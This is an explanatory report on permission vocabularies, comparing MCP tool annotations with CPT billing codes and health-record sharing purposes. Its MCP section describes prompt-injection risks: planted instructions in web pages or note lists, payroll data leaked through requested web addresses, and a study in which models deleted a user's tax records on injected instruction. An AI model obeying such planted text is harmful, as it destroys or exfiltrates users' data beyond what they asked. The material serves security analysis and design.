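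A tool's risk also depends on what other tools the agent has. The software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send information out. If an agent has all three, an attacker can trick it into sending out private data by planting an instruction in a web page or calendar event, even if every tool involved is labeled accurately.

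### Why hosts can't rely on the labels

A label comes from the same server as the tool it describes, so a malicious maker can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. The specification therefore requires client software, the part of the host that talks to servers, to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

Reviewers raised this problem when the labels were first discussed. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created MCP, asked how a client could use a label it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore labels from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call every label a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

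Untrusted labels add little when a host follows the cautious defaults. The host already treats a tool as destructive by default, so a maker who labels it destructive changes nothing. Only a label that presents the tool as safer than the default would change the host's behavior, and there is no reason to trust such a label from an unknown maker. Warnings from untrusted servers are therefore useful mainly to hosts that ignore the defaults.

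Labels are more useful when the host knows who wrote them. A company that runs its own servers can base rules on their labels. An honest maker's labels can also help prevent accidents, for example when the host shows the user which files an agent is about to delete while tidying. Policy software can weigh the labels alongside other evidence. The blog recommends network controls or a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach) to guarantee that a tool can't send data out. It also notes that most clients treat a server as trusted once it is installed, so someone who installs an unfamiliar server has in effect vouched for its labels.

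### How applications use the labels

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, turns the labels into an approval rule. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, used AI agents to trace the default behavior of 41 open-source hosts and toolkits for building agents. They found that Codex CLI asks the user before running a tool unless its labels meet one of these conditions:

- it is read-only and not destructive;
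- it is not destructive and doesn't reach outside parties.

Under this rule, the firm's agent can read the payroll without asking but must ask before publishing a post. It can also fetch a web page without asking if the fetching tool is labeled read-only. An attacker could exploit this by having the agent put payroll figures into the web address it requests, which would send them to whoever runs the site.

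Vaughan describes further settings that block an app's destructive or open-world tools altogether. Codex CLI treats a tool labeled both read-only and destructive as destructive, although under MCP's definitions the destructive label has no meaning for a read-only tool.

Most of the other hosts don't use the labels. By default, 32 of the 41 have no approval step, and in 39 of the 41, labeling a tool destructive made no difference to an ordinary call. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, does use the labels, and skips its usual prompt for read-only tools. The sample leaves out closed-source products, some of which also use labels. In *MCP plugin*, a feature request to the makers of the Payload content system, a developer reports that claude.ai groups tools by their labels and uses them to decide when to ask for confirmation. Payload's plugin generated tools automatically and gave developers no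 way to label them.

Yao and colleagues also tested whether a destructive label protects users when the host ignores it. They built a server with a tool for deleting notes and connected it to five low-cost models through four toolkits. The user asked the model to delete one note, "old draft", but the list of notes contained a planted instruction to delete "tax records 2025" as well. In the 400 runs where the label was the only safeguard, the models tried to delete the tax records 180 times and succeeded every time, though one of the five models never tried.

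Some server makers leave out safeguards because they expect the host to ask for confirmation. One server for the mapping program QGIS skips confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server. About 70% of all destructive tools also lack a destructive label, though the sample is consistent with anything from 43% to 88%.

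### How many tools have labels, and how many labels are wrong

Estimates of how many tools are labeled depend heavily on which servers are sampled. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 locally installed servers at random from MCP's official registry and got 195 to start. Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8% had no labels. 72 of the servers had labels on all their tools, and 122 had none. In a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers, only 41.5% of tools were unlabeled, so studies of well-known servers probably overstate how many tools are labeled.

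Trofimov and Novikov surveyed 98,291 tools on remote servers and found at least one label on 74.0%. But a single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and labeled all of them, and without that publisher the figure falls to 52.8%. More than half of all the tools were marked read-only but also had a value for `destructiveHint`, which is meaningless for read-only tools. Only 3.1% were labeled as performing a destructive operation. A smaller study, *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), found annotations on 325 of 1,856 tools, or 17.5%.

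Even MCP's own example server had labels on only one of its 18 tools until May 2026, when the project merged contributor olaservo's change, *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (2026).

Accuracy is harder to measure, because someone has to compare each label with the tool's code. The nearest figure comes from Yao and colleagues, who had language models read the code of 366 tools and judge which were destructive. About 5.4% of the destructive tools were labeled safe and had no confirmation step. The figure rises to at least 10.6% when the destructive tools that an initial filter missed are included. Some of those labels may be correct. Human reviewers checked a sample and disagreed with the models about 5 of the 56 tools the reviewers were sure of, judging each action reversible or harmless.

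Missing labels cause more trouble than false ones. Yao and colleagues paired each destructive tool with each of 25 applications and found that in 60.7% of the pairs, the tool would run without anyone's approval. If every application asked for approval unless a label marked the tool as safe, that share would fall to 5.4%. But users would have to approve harmless tools that the filter had flagged in 82.6% of pairs, up from 32.5%, because the makers of those tools hadn't labeled them safe.

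Software could check some labels before a user relies on them. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) studies tools whose written descriptions don't match their code, and recommends that client software check for consistency before offering a tool to a model. A similar check could catch a tool that is labeled read-only but deletes files.

### Proposals for more labels

Anyone who wants a new label can write a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP). A working group has to sponsor the proposal before the Model Context Protocol's Core Maintainers review it, and a proposal goes dormant after 180 days without a sponsor. According to the March 2026 blog post, five proposals for new labels or related features were open. Three would each add one label (`secretHint`, `unsafeOutputHint` and `trustedHint`), and a fourth would add a broad set for governance and user interfaces.

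The fifth, SEP-1913, covers trust and sensitivity. Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI wrote it after their companies ran into gaps while using MCP in production. Kapil Sharma of Microsoft (kapil8811) has submitted trial code for it, titled *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*. The code lets a server declare that a tool handles health, personal or financial data or login credentials, where data comes from and goes to, and how severe an action's outcome could be. The data categories would separate the payroll reader from the clock, and the destinations could separate the public post from the private appointment. A severity rating might distinguish a non-refundable flight from a refundable one.

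Another suggestion, from a commenter on Willison's newsletter, is to label tools for each part of the trifecta: reading private data, seeing untrusted content and being able to send data out. The host would never allow all three in a run that had already encountered untrusted content. This could close the web-address gap in Codex CLI's rule, provided that the maker of the fetching tool labels it as able to send data out.

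A fixed label still can't describe a tool whose risk changes from call to call. The file reader might open the payroll or a lunch menu, and its maker can't know which in advance. Morrow separately proposes checks just before a call.

In April 2026, MCP's contributors chartered an interest group to consider the proposals together. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists labels on results and labels that change between calls among its open questions. Morrow and Reichel lead the group. Of its eight initial members, three work for GitHub, two for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and one each for OpenAI, Cloudflare and the retailer Nordstrom. The members know the practical problems well, but none work for a hospital, a bank or a consumer organization, even though the proposed categories include health and financial data. The group can only make recommendations, but it can start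 a working group to sponsor a proposal.

### A few labels or many

One argument for keeping the set small is that a label is useful only if it affects what a host does. Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, objected to an early draft of the governance proposal because he couldn't tell how a client would behave differently. The blog suggests leaving out any label that wouldn't change a client's behavior, and using stronger controls wherever safety depends on the label being true. A small set is also less work for tool makers, many of whom don't fill in the four fields they already have. A bad label would also be slow to remove, because under a policy adopted in July 2026, a deprecated feature stays in the protocol for at least twelve months.

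Supporters of a larger set of labels can point to the payroll example, where private data can get out even though the labels are accurate. Companies that use MCP internally also want more labels than exist today. They can add them without waiting for a standard, because MCP lets makers attach extra fields under their own names. A company that controls both the server and the host can use such a field immediately, but other hosts won't recognize it. If each company invents its own field for "financial data", hosts will have to support every company's vocabulary, as they already do with OAuth scopes. A shared label is therefore most useful when a user connects an ordinary application to another company's trusted server.

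More labels would also require more defaults, and the trifecta makes those defaults difficult to choose. If hosts assume that an unlabeled tool reads private data, sees untrusted content and can send data out, a single unlabeled tool triggers the block. If they assume the opposite, a maker can avoid the block by leaving the labels out. More than half of the tools in Afsar's random sample were unlabeled, so either default would affect a large share of the tools people install.

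MCP has not accepted any of the proposed labels. The July 2026 revision added no tool annotations, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), so the vocabulary is still the four hints introduced in March 2025. The interest group's page on the MCP site still lists as an open question whether to have a few well-defined hints or a richer vocabulary.

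## Medical procedure codes, owned by a professional association

To be paid by an insurer, an American physician has to describe the work using Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), a fixed list of five-character codes for medical services. Federal rules require CPT for most billing, whereas a tool maker can leave MCP's labels blank. The American Medical Association (AMA), a trade association for physicians and medical students, publishes CPT, claims copyright in it and sells licenses to use it.

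### From a visit to a payment

A claim for payment contains at least a procedure code, which identifies what the clinician did, and a diagnosis code, which gives the reason. CPT code 01730, for example, is the procedure code for anesthesia for closed procedures on the upper arm bone and elbow. The insurer checks whether the patient's plan covers the procedure and whether the diagnosis justifies it, then looks up the price.

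Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, bases the price of a service on the relative value of its code. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, sets a value for each code that combines the physician's work, the costs of the practice and liability insurance. It adjusts these three parts for local costs and multiplies their total by a dollar amount called the conversion factor. The American Medical Association's *2027 Medicare Physician Payment Schedule and Quality Payment Program Proposed Rule Summary* (2026) puts the proposed factor for most physicians at $32.84, so a service with a total value of 3 would be priced at about $98.50 before local adjustments. Private insurers often set their rates as a percentage of Medicare's.

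A service without its own CPT code is hard to bill. The physician can use one of the "unlisted procedure" codes that CPT includes for each area of medicine, but has to send a written explanation, and the insurer decides case by case whether to pay and how much.

A new code can therefore change which work gets paid for without changing what physicians are allowed to do. In its final payment rule for 2027, CMS introduced separate billing for two things physicians were already free to do: hold appointments that several patients share, and spend time treating and counseling people with adverse effects from vaccines.

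### How the list became compulsory

PatientRightsAdvocate.org, a nonprofit that is suing the AMA for the right to publish the codes, describes their legal history in its *Complaint* (2026). The AMA published the first edition in 1966. In 1977 Congress told the agency that runs Medicare to establish a uniform coding system for physicians' services. In a 1983 agreement, the AMA gave the agency a free license for federal programs. In return, the agency promised to use CPT and no other system for physicians' services, and to require CPT wherever it had the authority.

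The requirement later spread to private insurance. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) directed the health department to choose standard codes for electronic transactions, and in 2000 the department chose CPT for physicians' services. A provider or insurer that doesn't use the required codes faces penalties of up to $50,000 per violation. At least 45 states also require CPT in some of their own programs.

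*CMS Considers Sweeping Changes to CPT® Coding System* (Tuten, 2026) reports CMS's observation that HIPAA itself doesn't mention CPT and that only the health department's (HHS's) interpretation of the Act does. HHS could therefore probably choose another code set by writing a new rule, although every insurer and medical practice would have to change its software and contracts.

### Who decides on a new code

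The CPT Editorial Panel has the final say over the codes. In a letter to the Senate's health committee, the American Medical Association (2025) listed its 21 voting seats:

| Seats | Whom they represent |
|---|---|
| 12 | national medical specialty organizations |
| 3 | health insurers' organizations |
| 2 | health professions other than physicians |
| 2 | the chair and vice chair |
| 1 | hospitals |
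| 1 | an at-large organization |

Insurers vote on the codes they will pay for, whereas none of the first members of MCP's interest group worked for a bank or hospital. No seat on the panel is reserved for patients. CMS, the largest buyer of the services, has a liaison who can comment but not vote, though its representative could vote until at least 2018. The AMA's letter says the specialty organizations appoint their 12 members, while the nonprofit's complaint says the AMA's own board selects the panel.

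A new code goes through these steps:

1. A specialty society, a manufacturer or any other interested party submits an application with proposed wording and evidence.
2. The panel posts its agenda 60 days before it meets. Anyone can ask to be an "interested party", which allows them to read the application. Advisers from more than 100 professional societies can also comment.
3. The panel votes and publishes a summary of its decisions about two weeks after the meeting.
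4. The AMA releases the next year's codes around the start of September, and most take effect on January 1.

To get a permanent code, a service generally needs published evidence that it works, regulatory clearance for any device or drug involved, and widespread use by clinicians across the country. New services struggle to meet the last condition because few clinicians will offer something that insurers don't pay for. The panel therefore also issues temporary codes, which expire after five years unless the panel renews them. A temporary code lets insurers and researchers count how often clinicians perform the service, but Medicare usually sets no national price for it.

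Companies have a lot at stake in these decisions. In July 2026 Representative Diana Harshbarger questioned whether makers of competing technologies had pushed the panel to revisit the codes for peripheral nerve stimulation, a treatment that uses electrical pulses. The complaint against the AMA cites her question but offers no evidence of such pressure.

### Diagnosis codes, kept by governments

The diagnosis codes on the same claim come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization (WHO) maintains and countries adapt. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publishes a more detailed version, ICD-10-CM. Anyone can download it for free, and federal officials run the public meetings on proposed changes.

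Public control doesn't prevent disputes over categories. The tenth edition of the ICD listed "transsexualism" among mental and behavioral disorders. Many transgender people and clinicians objected that this treated being transgender as an illness, but deleting the entry could have left patients without a code for care they wanted insurers or public health systems to cover. In the eleventh edition, which member states adopted in 2019, the WHO replaced "transsexualism" with "gender incongruence" and moved the entry to a new chapter on sexual health. Some advocates still opposed keeping a diagnosis for children. The United States still uses its own version of the tenth edition, so insurance claims there use a code from the chapter on mental disorders.

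The change shows that a category can matter both as a description of a person and as a condition for payment. Moving the entry to another chapter answered part of the first objection and kept the means of payment. Procedure codes have drawn similar objections. BenefitsPRO (2025) reports that Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate health committee, cited the CPT codes related to treating gender dysphoria in children when he criticized how the AMA runs the program.

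The US government also maintains its own list of procedures, ICD-10-PCS, which hospitals use for inpatients. Despite the name, it isn't a WHO product. Each code has seven characters, which specify details such as the body part, the type of operation and the surgical approach, so a code resembles a structured OAuth request more than a fixed scope. In July 2026 CMS asked whether it could use these codes instead of CPT to pay physicians for procedures. The codes were not designed to describe an ordinary office visit, so CMS would still need others for much of what physicians do.

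### Choosing the better-paid code

Physicians and hospitals pick the codes, so they have a reason to choose the better-paid code when prices differ. Choosing one that the patient's record doesn't support is called upcoding.

In *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (2005), the economist Leemore Dafny studied how hospitals coded patients after Medicare changed its prices. Medicare pays hospitals a fixed amount per admission, based on the patient's diagnosis group. Many groups came in pairs, and the better-paid group in each pair was for patients who had complications or were at least 70. In 1988 Medicare dropped the age test, which changed the prices for 43% of admissions. The price gap between the two groups grew much more in some pairs than in others, so Dafny could compare how hospitals coded patients in each pair.

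Hospitals moved more patients into the "with complications" group where the payment gap had grown most, and for-profit hospitals did so more than others. An earlier version of the study estimated the extra payments at $330 million to $425 million a year. Dafny found little evidence that hospitals admitted more of these patients or treated them more intensively, so the change was mainly in how they described patients. Some of the new codes may have been accurate, because higher payments also give hospitals a reason to record real complications they used to ignore.

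CPT codes have a problem similar to that of hospital diagnosis groups. The codes divide office visits into levels by complexity, and physicians are paid more for higher levels. The health department's inspector general had professional coders compare a random sample of 2010 Medicare claims for visits with the patients' medical records. *Improper Payments for Evaluation and Management Services Cost Medicare Billions in 2010* (2014) reported that 42% of the claims had the wrong code. Some of the errors lowered the physician's payment, but more raised it. Miscoded claims and claims that lacked documentation accounted for an estimated $6.7 billion in improper payments, or 21% of what Medicare spent on such visits that year. An audit like this can't separate deliberate upcoding from confusion about the levels.

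Insurers can misuse the codes too. The American Medical Association's *Case on misuse of CPT code to hide administrative costs can proceed* describes *Peters v. Aetna*, a lawsuit alleging that an insurer used a CPT code to make administrative costs look like medical care. The AMA supported the patient, arguing that the codes are only for services delivered to patients. An appeals court revived part of the case.

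### The committee that recommends relative values

Once a code exists, another AMA committee, the Relative Value Scale Update Committee (RUC), recommends how much the code should be worth. The RUC consists mostly of physicians from specialty societies. It relies on surveys in which physicians who perform a service estimate the time and effort involved. CMS makes the final decision, but it proposed to accept 88% of the committee's recommendations for 2027.

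These values affect how pay is divided among specialties, because Medicare has to offset most increases with cuts elsewhere. If the value of a common operation goes up, the conversion factor for everyone goes down slightly. Open Minds' *Final Medicare Physician Fee Schedule For 2026* reports CMS's view that Medicare has long paid too much for some procedures and too little for work that takes a lot of time, such as primary care.

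In *Industry Input in Policy Making* (2019), David Chan and Michael Dickstein looked for bias in the committee's recommendations. They measured how closely the specialties proposing a value were affiliated with those on the committee, based on the services they had in common. A one-standard-deviation increase in affiliation raised the resulting price by 10%. Proposals from closely affiliated specialties also came with weaker survey data.

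But private insurers followed the prices from affiliated proposals more closely than other prices. Chan and Dickstein suggest that committee members may know useful things that the surveys miss about services similar to their own. An outside committee might be less biased but also less informed.

CMS has begun to override the committee more broadly. For 2026 it cut the values of most services that aren't based on time by 2.5%, reasoning that physicians become more efficient at procedures. The proposal covered 7,267 codes and exempted 389, according to the American College of Osteopathic Internists (ACOI, 2025). A uniform cut doesn't rely on the surveys, but it treats a procedure that has become much faster the same as one that hasn't changed.

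### One code for a package of services

Some surgical codes cover both the operation and the follow-up visits over the next 10 or 90 days, so Medicare pays for those visits whether or not they happen. The Society of Interventional Radiology's *CY 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule (MPFS) Proposed Rule Summary* (2026) says data suggest that physicians provide fewer visits than the payments cover. The AMA says the data collection was flawed. Either way, a single code makes it hard to see which visits took place, much as a broad permission scope makes it hard to see which operations an agent needs.

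The AMA is dividing up one such package, maternity care. From January 2027, new codes will replace a structure in which one code could cover care before, during and after birth. The AMA argues that the added detail will let patients see what they are paying for and help researchers study why mothers die. CMS asked for comments on keeping the old packages under its own codes. The AMA said that keeping them would create unnecessary confusion.

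CMS can do this because it writes a second set of codes, including the G codes, for services and supplies that CPT doesn't cover. The American Society of Hematology interprets CMS's recent proposals for new G codes as a sign that the agency may move away from CPT for Medicare payment.

A government agency can also get around a legal limit by changing its categories. Under federal law, the value of an existing code can fall by at most 19% in one year, but the limit doesn't apply to new codes. For 2027, CMS proposed combining the CPT codes for monitoring patients remotely into four new G codes. The AMA says this would let large cuts to the monthly supply payments take effect immediately instead of over several years. The AMA has an interest in opposing the cuts, but the example shows why a rule that protects a category is weak if whoever sets the categories can replace that category.

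### Assistive, augmentative and autonomous software

The CPT panel has also written categories for medical AI. An appendix that took effect in 2022 sorts services by how much of the work the software does:

| Class | What the software does | What the physician does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | detects clinically relevant data | interprets the data and reports on it |
| Augmentative | analyzes or measures data to produce a clinically meaningful result | interprets the result and reports on it |
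| Autonomous | interprets data and reaches its own clinical conclusion | doesn't take part at that point |

A program that marks suspicious spots on a scan is assistive, one that measures a tumor is augmentative, and one that reports whether a patient has a disease is autonomous. The panel divided the autonomous class into three levels. At the first, the software suggests a diagnosis or treatment, and a clinician has to act before anything happens. At the second, the software starts the process but alerts a clinician, who can override it. At the third, the software goes ahead unless a clinician contests it.

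The class affects payment mainly by establishing whether there is any physician's work to value, though it doesn't determine whether an insurer covers a service or how much the insurer pays. Photographing the retina to look for disease has one code if a physician interprets the images and another, 92229, if software does so autonomously. Medicare's value for 92229 includes practice costs but nothing for physician's work. This is awkward for the AMA, which represents physicians and also decides when a service counts as needing one.

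The exact wording of a code can matter more than its class. For 2027, CMS proposed to move ten codes for software that analyzes laboratory tests from the laboratory fee schedule to the physician fee schedule, where regional contractors would set the prices. It chose the codes by their CPT descriptions, classifying a service as software if its description mentioned only a computer analysis and no laboratory method. The panel's wording therefore determined which payment system CMS proposed to apply, even though the software category was CMS's own.

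Demand for these codes is growing. The 2027 edition has 299 new codes, ten of them for AI (Twenter, 2026, *AMA releases CPT 2027 code set with 299 new codes*). In 2024 the panel created a committee to advise it on digital medicine and AI. An AMA page copied in *AMA CMAA 9-2025* (2025) states that the panel keeps "sole authority" over the codes and that its thinking on AI is still changing.

### The dispute over private ownership

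Using the codes in software costs a medical practice $82.50 a year plus $18.50 for each user, so a practice with 20 users pays $452.50. A health plan pays 24 cents per member, or $240,000 for a million members. A printed copy costs $137.89.

These fees are a large part of the AMA's income. Cassidy (2025) noted in his first letter to the association that books and digital content brought in $281.4 million of its $513.2 million revenue in 2024. In 2025 they brought in $296.4 million, or $267.5 million after expenses. The AMA doesn't report CPT licensing revenue separately, but Medical Economics (2026) cites estimates of around $300 million a year.

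Cassidy accused the AMA of abusing a "government-backed monopoly" and said patients ultimately pay the fees through higher medical costs. The AMA replied that the fees are modest and that it maintains the codes at no cost to the government. The AMA has the better argument on cost to patients. Medicare and Medicaid alone spend over $2 trillion a year, and $300 million is about 0.015% of that, so few patients would notice even if practices and insurers passed on the whole amount.

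The upkeep argument is weaker, because revenue from books and digital content was about ten times the related expenses the AMA reported. Some costs of running the panel may appear elsewhere in the accounts. Cassidy had asked how much CPT earned, what it cost to produce and how the AMA set its prices. The AMA replied with a list of the license fees but answered none of these questions, and Cassidy sent a second letter in December 2025.

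The AMA's better defense is its expertise. Somebody has to know whether two operations differ enough to need separate codes, and the panel has advisers from most of medicine. Healthcare Dive quotes the AMA's claim to bring "unmatched scale, expertise, and legitimacy" to the job. Its legitimacy is open to question, since about 26% of US physicians belong to the association, according to a figure cited in Cassidy's letter. And the panel could keep its physicians and advisers without the AMA owning the codes, if the government paid for the work and published them for free.

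PatientRightsAdvocate.org sued in August 2026, asking a federal court to let it post the 2026 CPT codebook online for free. It argues that the codes have become part of the law, which the Supreme Court said in 2020 nobody can own. That case was about material produced for a state legislature, though, and the CPT panel is private. In 1997 a federal appeals court barred the AMA from enforcing its copyright because the 1983 agreement had stopped the government from using a competing system, but it rejected the argument that government adoption had ended the copyright. The AMA later gave up its right to exclude competitors. It told Becker's Hospital Review, in *AMA sued over CPT billing code copyright*, that it would "vigorously defend" its rights in the codes.

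In April 2026, House Oversight chair James Comer wrote to CMS asking whether the complexity of the codes makes improper billing easier and what prevents the agency from moving away from them, Fierce Healthcare reports. CMS then requested public comments by September 14 on license costs, alternatives to CPT and other ways of governing the codes. A request for information doesn't oblige the agency to do anything, as Physicians Practice (2026) notes. So far, CPT remains in use and the AMA still controls it.

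Some critics want smaller changes. The ACAAI, a professional society of allergists, proposed that the AMA broadcast the meetings of both committees live, keep public archives and disclose more about licensing. These changes would make it easier to see who asked for a code and why, but they wouldn't give patients a vote.

### Paying afterwards and permitting beforehand

A CPT code usually authorizes payment for something that has already happened. An insurer that spots a wrong code can refuse to pay or recover the money later, and an auditor can compare the code with the medical record. When an agent asks to send a firm's invoices, there is not yet a record to check, and canceling the permission afterwards won't recall the invoices. An agent permission system can therefore tolerate fewer wrong labels than a billing system.

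Prior authorization is a closer parallel. For some services, insurers require physicians to submit the procedure and diagnosis codes and get approval before treating the patient. Approval may take days, which would be impractical for an agent that takes hundreds of small actions an hour but might be acceptable for a large payment.

The evidence on upcoding is relevant whenever the party choosing a category benefits from the choice. For example, the maker of an MCP tool has a reason to label it read-only if that spares users a prompt. Dafny's results suggest watching for mislabeling where neighboring categories are treated very differently. But hospitals had money at stake, and a tool maker's gain from avoiding a prompt may be too small to produce the same effect.

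Agent permissions could also borrow the idea of CPT's unlisted codes. Instead of being refused automatically, an action with no category would be described by the agent and reviewed by a person. CPT's temporary codes also make it possible to track how often people use something new before anyone decides where it belongs. CPT's annual schedule would be harder to copy, since developers can publish new tools on any day of the year.

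Regulators who might someday require a particular vocabulary for agents can learn most from the 1983 agreement. The government obtained free use of the codes for its own programs, then required everyone else to use them without securing free use for them too. The government could more easily have asked for free public access before it made the codes compulsory, when the AMA still needed the government to adopt them.

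## Health record sharing, where the requester declares the purpose

In American health care, SMART on FHIR scopes are permission categories that name the types of record an application may open, and nearly every large software vendor uses them in the same way. Another set of categories, which has led to two federal lawsuits, describes why one organization is requesting another's records, such as for treatment or payment. The requester declares the purpose, and the hospital that holds the record has little means of checking it.

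### Scopes for types of record

FHIR is a standard format for health data. It divides a patient's chart into record types, such as Condition for diagnoses and Observation for test results and vital signs. Health Level Seven (HL7), a nonprofit standards body, publishes FHIR along with SMART, whose rules for connecting outside applications to health records appear in HL7's *Smart App Launch Implementation Guide*. SMART uses OAuth but gives every vendor the same grammar for writing scopes. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide*, which adapts FHIR for the United States, sets out these parts:

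| Part of the scope | Options | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Who | `patient`, `user` or `system` | one patient's records, whatever the signed-in person may see, or software acting on its own |
| Record type | `Observation`, `Condition` and others | the part of the chart |
| Operations | any of `c`, `r`, `u`, `d`, `s` | create, read, update, delete, search |
| Filter (optional) | for example, a category | narrows the record type |

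The scope `patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory` lets an application read and search one patient's laboratory results. A working scope also includes the web address of the list that defines "laboratory". Without the `category` filter, the application would also get vital signs and social history, according to the plain-language descriptions in Wasatch's *Scopes Reference*. With `cu` instead of `rs`, it could create and update results but not read them.

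The filter was added after version 1, which authorized access by whole record type. HL7's *SMART Application Launch Framework Implementation Guide Release 1.0.0* defended broad access as common practice. In 2020 the Argonaut Project, an industry group, began work on narrower scopes. HL7's *SMART App Launch* gives the example of an application that asks for "all vital signs" rather than "all observations".

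Federal rules then made the grammar hard for vendors to avoid. In 2020 the health department made support for SMART a condition of certifying health record software, and Medicare pays hospitals less if they don't use certified software. A 2024 rule named SMART version 2 as the replacement for version 1, which lacks the filters. US Core also requires each server to publish the scopes it supports, so developers can look them up before requesting access.

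The scopes have caused little trouble, partly because a server can apply them by looking at the data. A blood test is an Observation regardless of who asks for it. Some cases are awkward because a record can belong to two categories, and HL7 lets an application read it with a scope for either one. For example, a housing questionnaire filed under both "survey" and "social history" would be visible to an application with permission for surveys alone.

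However, SMART scopes have no field for purpose, so an application that reads test results to send reminders has the same scope as one that reads results to sell them to a marketing company.

### The purposes a requester can declare

A clinic often needs records from hospitals it has never dealt with. It can request them through Carequality, a private framework that links health data networks, or through the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA), a national framework that Congress called for in 2016. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC), part of the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, oversees TEFCA, and the nonprofit Sequoia Project runs it.

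Hospitals, clinics and software companies join TEFCA through a Qualified Health Information Network (QHIN). King & Spalding's *Navigating Recent Developments in the Health Information Technology Sector* explains that the frameworks leave it to the networks to make sure their members' requests are legitimate. Each network is therefore responsible for checking requests from companies that pay it.

The Sequoia Project's *Exchange Purposes (XPs)* (2026) contains the list of purposes in force since August 3, 2026:

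| Purpose | Code | Must the holder of the records respond? | Can it charge the requester? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment, by a vetted provider | `T-TRTMNT` | Yes, if it is a health care provider | No |
| Treatment, other | `T-TREAT` | No, but it should | No |
| Access by the patient | `T-IAS` | Yes | No |
| Payment | `T-PYMNT` | No | Yes |
| Health care operations | `T-HCO` | No, but it should | Yes |
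| Public health | `T-PH` | No, but it should | Yes |
| Government benefits | `T-GOVDTRM` | No, but it should | Yes |
| Social Security disability | `T-GOVDTRM-SSD` | Yes, once it has opted in | The agency may pay a rate fixed by law |

Companies that run health apps for patients must also answer `T-TRTMNT` requests if they support responses and the patient has chosen to share. Health care operations has six narrower codes, for care coordination, insurers' quality reporting, quality improvement, population-based activities, patient safety and performance review. Public health has two, for sending case reports and laboratory reports. One more code only accompanies Social Security requests. That brings the total to 17, up from nine in The Sequoia Project's *Exchange Purposes (XPs)* (2024).

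Most of the new codes subdivide purposes for which responding to a request is optional. For those purposes, networks can choose their partners and negotiate fees. TEFCA's Governing Council plans to consider in February 2028 whether to restore a ban on discrimination for some of them.

### A request marked "treatment"

Suppose a patient moves to a new city and books an appointment at a clinic there. The clinic requests the patient's old records as follows:

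1. Its software sends a query with the patient's details, a date range, the clinic's provider or tax number and the code `T-TRTMNT`. By attaching the code, the clinic attests that the request meets TEFCA's rules and the law.
2. The clinic's network passes the query to other networks, which look for a matching patient.
3. A hospital finds the patient in its files. It can look up the clinic in TEFCA's directory to confirm that the clinic has passed vetting for this code.
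4. The hospital must send at least the standard set of data it holds, free of charge, unless an exception applies. For example, it can refuse if the law forbids the disclosure.

The hospital can check the clinic's number and vetting status and compare the patient's details with its files. It can't check that the appointment exists, because the request doesn't have to identify it and the proof is in the clinic's records. It also can't see what the clinic does with the chart afterwards. Hospital staff could phone the clinic and ask, but that would defeat the point of an automated exchange.

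The rules give requesters a reason to label their requests as treatment. If an insurer's contractor asks for a chart under the payment code, the hospital can charge or refuse. But if the contractor works for a vetted clinic and marks the request as treatment, the hospital has to send the chart for free. This resembles the incentive behind upcoding, except that an auditor can at least compare a billing code with the patient's record.

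The term "treatment" is also broad enough to dispute. HIPAA's definition includes coordinating and managing care, which a provider can do with a third party, so a company that never examines anyone may have a plausible claim to be helping with treatment.

### Epic and Particle Health

Epic sells the most widely used health record software in the United States. In 2021 it released a product that lets insurers retrieve and analyze records in bulk. Particle Health, a smaller company that retrieved records through Carequality, began offering a similar product in 2023 to insurers that also provide care.

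In *Memorandum and Order*, a federal court ruling, Buchwald (2025) recounts how the companies fell out. Much of the account is Particle's version, because the judge took its factual claims as true, as courts do when deciding whether a lawsuit can go ahead.

In late 2023 Epic learned that a vendor was using Particle to collect records for Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan. The vendor used them to report on gaps in care, such as overdue screenings. Epic objected, but Particle considered the reports part of treatment. Both positions were reasonable, because a gap report can prompt a doctor to call a patient and can also help an insurer improve its quality scores.

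In March 2024 Epic filed a dispute with Carequality, alleging that Particle's customers were falsely marking requests as treatment and that Particle's system hid who was asking. The dispute concerned three customers, but Epic stopped answering requests from 34, about a fifth of Particle's customer base. Particle says Epic promised to restore access only to customers that stopped using Particle. One customer, the analytics company XCures, moved to another supplier and soon got its access back.

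Epic also began requiring a committee of 15 volunteers from its software customers to approve each new Particle customer. Particle says approval used to take less than two days but then often took more than a month.

While Carequality was considering the dispute, Particle dropped two of the three customers after confirming that their requests weren't for treatment. Epic told hospitals that one of those customers had used records to find potential plaintiffs for class action lawsuits. Carequality's panel met 14 times, and the organization issued its decision in October 2024:

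| Issue | Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the customers | improperly marked requests as treatment | a 12-month ban |
| The third customer | could request records for treatment | Particle had to obtain assurances from it |
| Hiding who was asking | Particle didn't do this | none |
| Particle's checks on customers | fairly robust, but missed false information | a six-month corrective plan |
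| Epic's refusal to list some customers | generally permissible, but without clear criteria for treatment | Epic had to write criteria and process new entries within two weeks for six months |

Carequality also said it did not believe Epic was treating Particle differently from other networks.

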